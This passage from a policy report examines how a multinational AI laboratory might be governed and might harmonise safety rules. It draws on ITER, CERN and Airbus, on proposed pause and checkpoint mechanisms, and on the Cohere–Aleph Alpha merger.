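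Belfield suggests, more modestly, that an allied project could give rivals edited versions of its risk assessments and tell them when a large training run would begin. The main purpose would be to reassure them, but their testers would also learn which dangers the allies had looked for and could test for them too.

### CERN, Airbus and ITER

Advocates of joint laboratories often cite the European particle physics laboratory CERN, the aircraft maker Airbus and the ITER fusion project. Each had members with different safety rules and arrived at a single set in its own way.

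ITER is the most relevant precedent because its members include rivals. China, the EU, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the US are building an experimental reactor in southern France. The project follows the host country's nuclear rules rather than a negotiated compromise between the members' own. Article 14 of the ITER Agreement requires the organisation to observe French law on nuclear safety, radiation protection and licensing, so parts from Korean or Russian factories have to satisfy a French regulator.

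In January 2022 that regulator refused to let ITER start welding sections of the reactor vessel together. It wanted more evidence about radiation shielding and about whether the foundations could carry the extra weight. It was also concerned about sections from South Korea whose edges didn't line up. ITER's seven members had in effect given a cautious outsider a veto. They could not outvote the regulator, and the organisation had to repair the sections.

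CERN sits on the border between France and Switzerland and writes its own safety rules. Each member country has one vote on CERN's governing council. CERN used to deal with the French and Swiss radiation authorities separately, but in 2010 all three signed an agreement that put their work under one framework. This solution is closer to harmonisation than ITER's, although the two host countries have much more influence over radiation safety than the other members.

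Airbus had to satisfy aviation regulators in several countries. In 1970 European authorities began writing common codes for large aircraft and engines, partly because consortia such as Airbus needed them. The authorities based the code for large airliners on the American one. A joint product therefore helped to create a common standard, much of which came from a country outside the consortium.

| | Bridge-power blueprint | US-led partnership | ITER |
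|---|---|---|---|
| Members | Countries with AI strengths outside the US and China | The US, its allies and Western companies | Seven members, including rivals |
| Votes | No rule | The US decides after consulting | Unanimity on major decisions |
| Who can stop the work | Not stated | The US government | The members or the French regulator |
| Who holds the results | Founders decide; the authors assume licensing | A central operator or licensed organisations | All members share the knowledge |
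| Leaving | No terms | Members may withdraw | Possible after ten years, but a member still owes its share of construction |

An AI laboratory could accept the law of its host country, as ITER does, but the host would lose control once someone copied the weights abroad. The host's law would also need to cover the dangerous stage. The EU's AI Act exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, so a European regulator might be able to block a release but not a training run.

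### Rules for stopping a project

Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) proposes much more specific mechanisms in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*. They are meant for a project that the US government runs alone, but a multinational laboratory could use many of them.

Technical teams would report to the project's leaders at regular intervals, whenever a model showed one of a list of dangerous abilities, and whenever effective compute (computing power adjusted for improvements in algorithms) grew by a set amount. OpenAI's framework at the time called for new tests each time effective compute doubled, Anthropic's each time it quadrupled, and Google DeepMind's each time it grew six-fold. A project that increased effective compute 64-fold would run six rounds of tests under OpenAI's rule, three under Anthropic's and two under Google DeepMind's. Partners who brought these rules to a shared laboratory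 would have to choose between them.

The project would report dangerous capabilities well before they required a pause. For instance, it might report a model that completed 20% of a set of dangerous tasks and pause work at 50%. Either the technical staff or the leadership could order an emergency pause. At formal checkpoints, work would stop unless the developers showed that the next stage was safe.

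Urgent warnings would have their own channel. Hastings-Woodhouse bases it on CRITIC, which the US set up in 1959 to send critical intelligence to the president and other officials. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time for a warning to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. It sent each message to all its recipients at once. A multinational laboratory could do the same for its member governments, so that none of them learned about an emergency afterwards, as NASA did with the fire on Mir.

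Employees could also dispute a safety decision through a representative who kept their names secret, and the project would have to resolve the dispute. Hastings-Woodhouse relies on American whistleblower law to protect these employees. A multinational project would need its own guarantee of protection, because a Korean engineer working in Germany for a treaty organisation might not know which country's law applied.

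A board of technical experts would have binding authority over whether to start new training runs or give models more freedom to act. In the American version, Congress would grant that authority, while a multinational board would probably need a treaty. A separate team would estimate the risk of the whole project at each checkpoint, which would help catch hazards that partners miss when each checks only its own part.

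Governments may prefer to put ministers in charge. Germany's digital ministry, BMDS, describes a Franco-German project with the French developer Mistral AI and the German software company SAP. Ministers from both countries would chair its board, steer the work and coordinate the companies' contributions. Ministers answer to voters, but compared with an expert board, they may know less about the technology and have more to gain from an announcement on schedule.

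### Objections and replies

A multinational laboratory might add another competitor to the AI race. Abecassis and colleagues reply that it wouldn't need to dominate the frontier or satisfy shareholders, and that competition for researchers could lead other laboratories to improve their own practices in response to its good ones. But they also promise members stronger militaries and warn that time to act is running out, and both arguments would put pressure on the laboratory to hurry. The effect on the race also depends on which developers the laboratory replaces. The number of frontier competitors would fall by two if three of them merged, but rise by one if three developers behind the frontier merged and caught up.

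A multinational project might also be too slow. ITER's members signed their agreement in 2006, and the organisation now plans to start research operations in 2034. If the cost of a leading training run rises 2.4 times a year, a two-year delay would make the run almost six times as expensive. Belfield proposes ordering the next generation of chips in advance and starting with a pilot. The laboratory could also let managers make routine decisions and save the members' votes for a few important ones. Belfield noted in 2024 that companies did frontier training runs only once or twice a year. With two runs a year and separate votes on training and release, members would vote four times a year.

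Concentrating the best chips and researchers in one project could give its leaders dangerous power. Belfield argues that several governments would find it harder than one to hide a training run or misuse the result. The argument is more convincing if each government has a real veto than if one decides and informs the others. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends planning how to respond if people inside the project try to seize power.

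Another worry, which Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, calls "sovereignty theatre", is that members might spend billions to look independent while still relying on foreign technology. According to Fortune (2026), Leicht wrote in January 2026 that the middle powers' share of AI's benefits depends on computing power, much of it from supply chains under American or Chinese control. Abecassis and colleagues acknowledge that their partnership would need American chips.

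The partners would depend on the US for chips. The US could refuse to sell them more, but it couldn't take back a model they had already trained. The US could also attach safety or security conditions to the chips, as it did with G42. The partnership might then follow American rules that its members had no vote on.

### A live case: Cohere and Aleph Alpha

Most of these designs, like existing joint projects, bring together countries with similar safety cultures, so even a successful project would provide little evidence about whether safety norms spread between rivals.

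The Canadian-German merger of Cohere and Aleph Alpha has the same limitation. Both companies were among the first to sign the EU's code of practice. If the merged company follows the code, it will be continuing a commitment both firms made before the merger.

The Canadian and German governments also announced a digital alliance in December 2025 and followed it with a joint declaration on AI, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance* (2026). The companies announced their plan in April, and Riehl reported in September that they expected to complete the deal by the end of 2026. They had not announced its completion by late November.

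Cohere's shareholders would receive about 90% of the combined company, according to Tech.eu's *Aleph Alpha to be acquired by Cohere* (2026). If every share carries the same vote, Aleph Alpha's shareholders could not block a decision about safety. Aleph Alpha's managers would have more influence, as its co-chief executive, Ilhan Scheer, is due to become chief operating officer and its Heidelberg office would become a research centre.

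The companies' public statements are vague about safety. In the April announcement published by Schwarz Digits, Cohere chief executive Aidan Gomez mentioned shared values of privacy, security and responsible innovation. The announcement doesn't specify who will test the joint models or who could stop a release. In September, Cohere (2026) promised "unique governance safeguards tied to digital sovereignty".

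Some of these safeguards became clearer on 26 November. *Deutsch-kanadische Kooperation* (Knauth, 2026) reported that the German government plans to buy a stake in Cohere for a symbolic one euro. The stake comes with extensive special rights, and the government is considering a larger investment. Cohere has promised to help make Germany more competitive in AI and to protect jobs, research and investment there.

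A government could use a similar share to require independent tests or block the release of a dangerous model. The guarantees that Germany's digital ministry has described don't mention either power.
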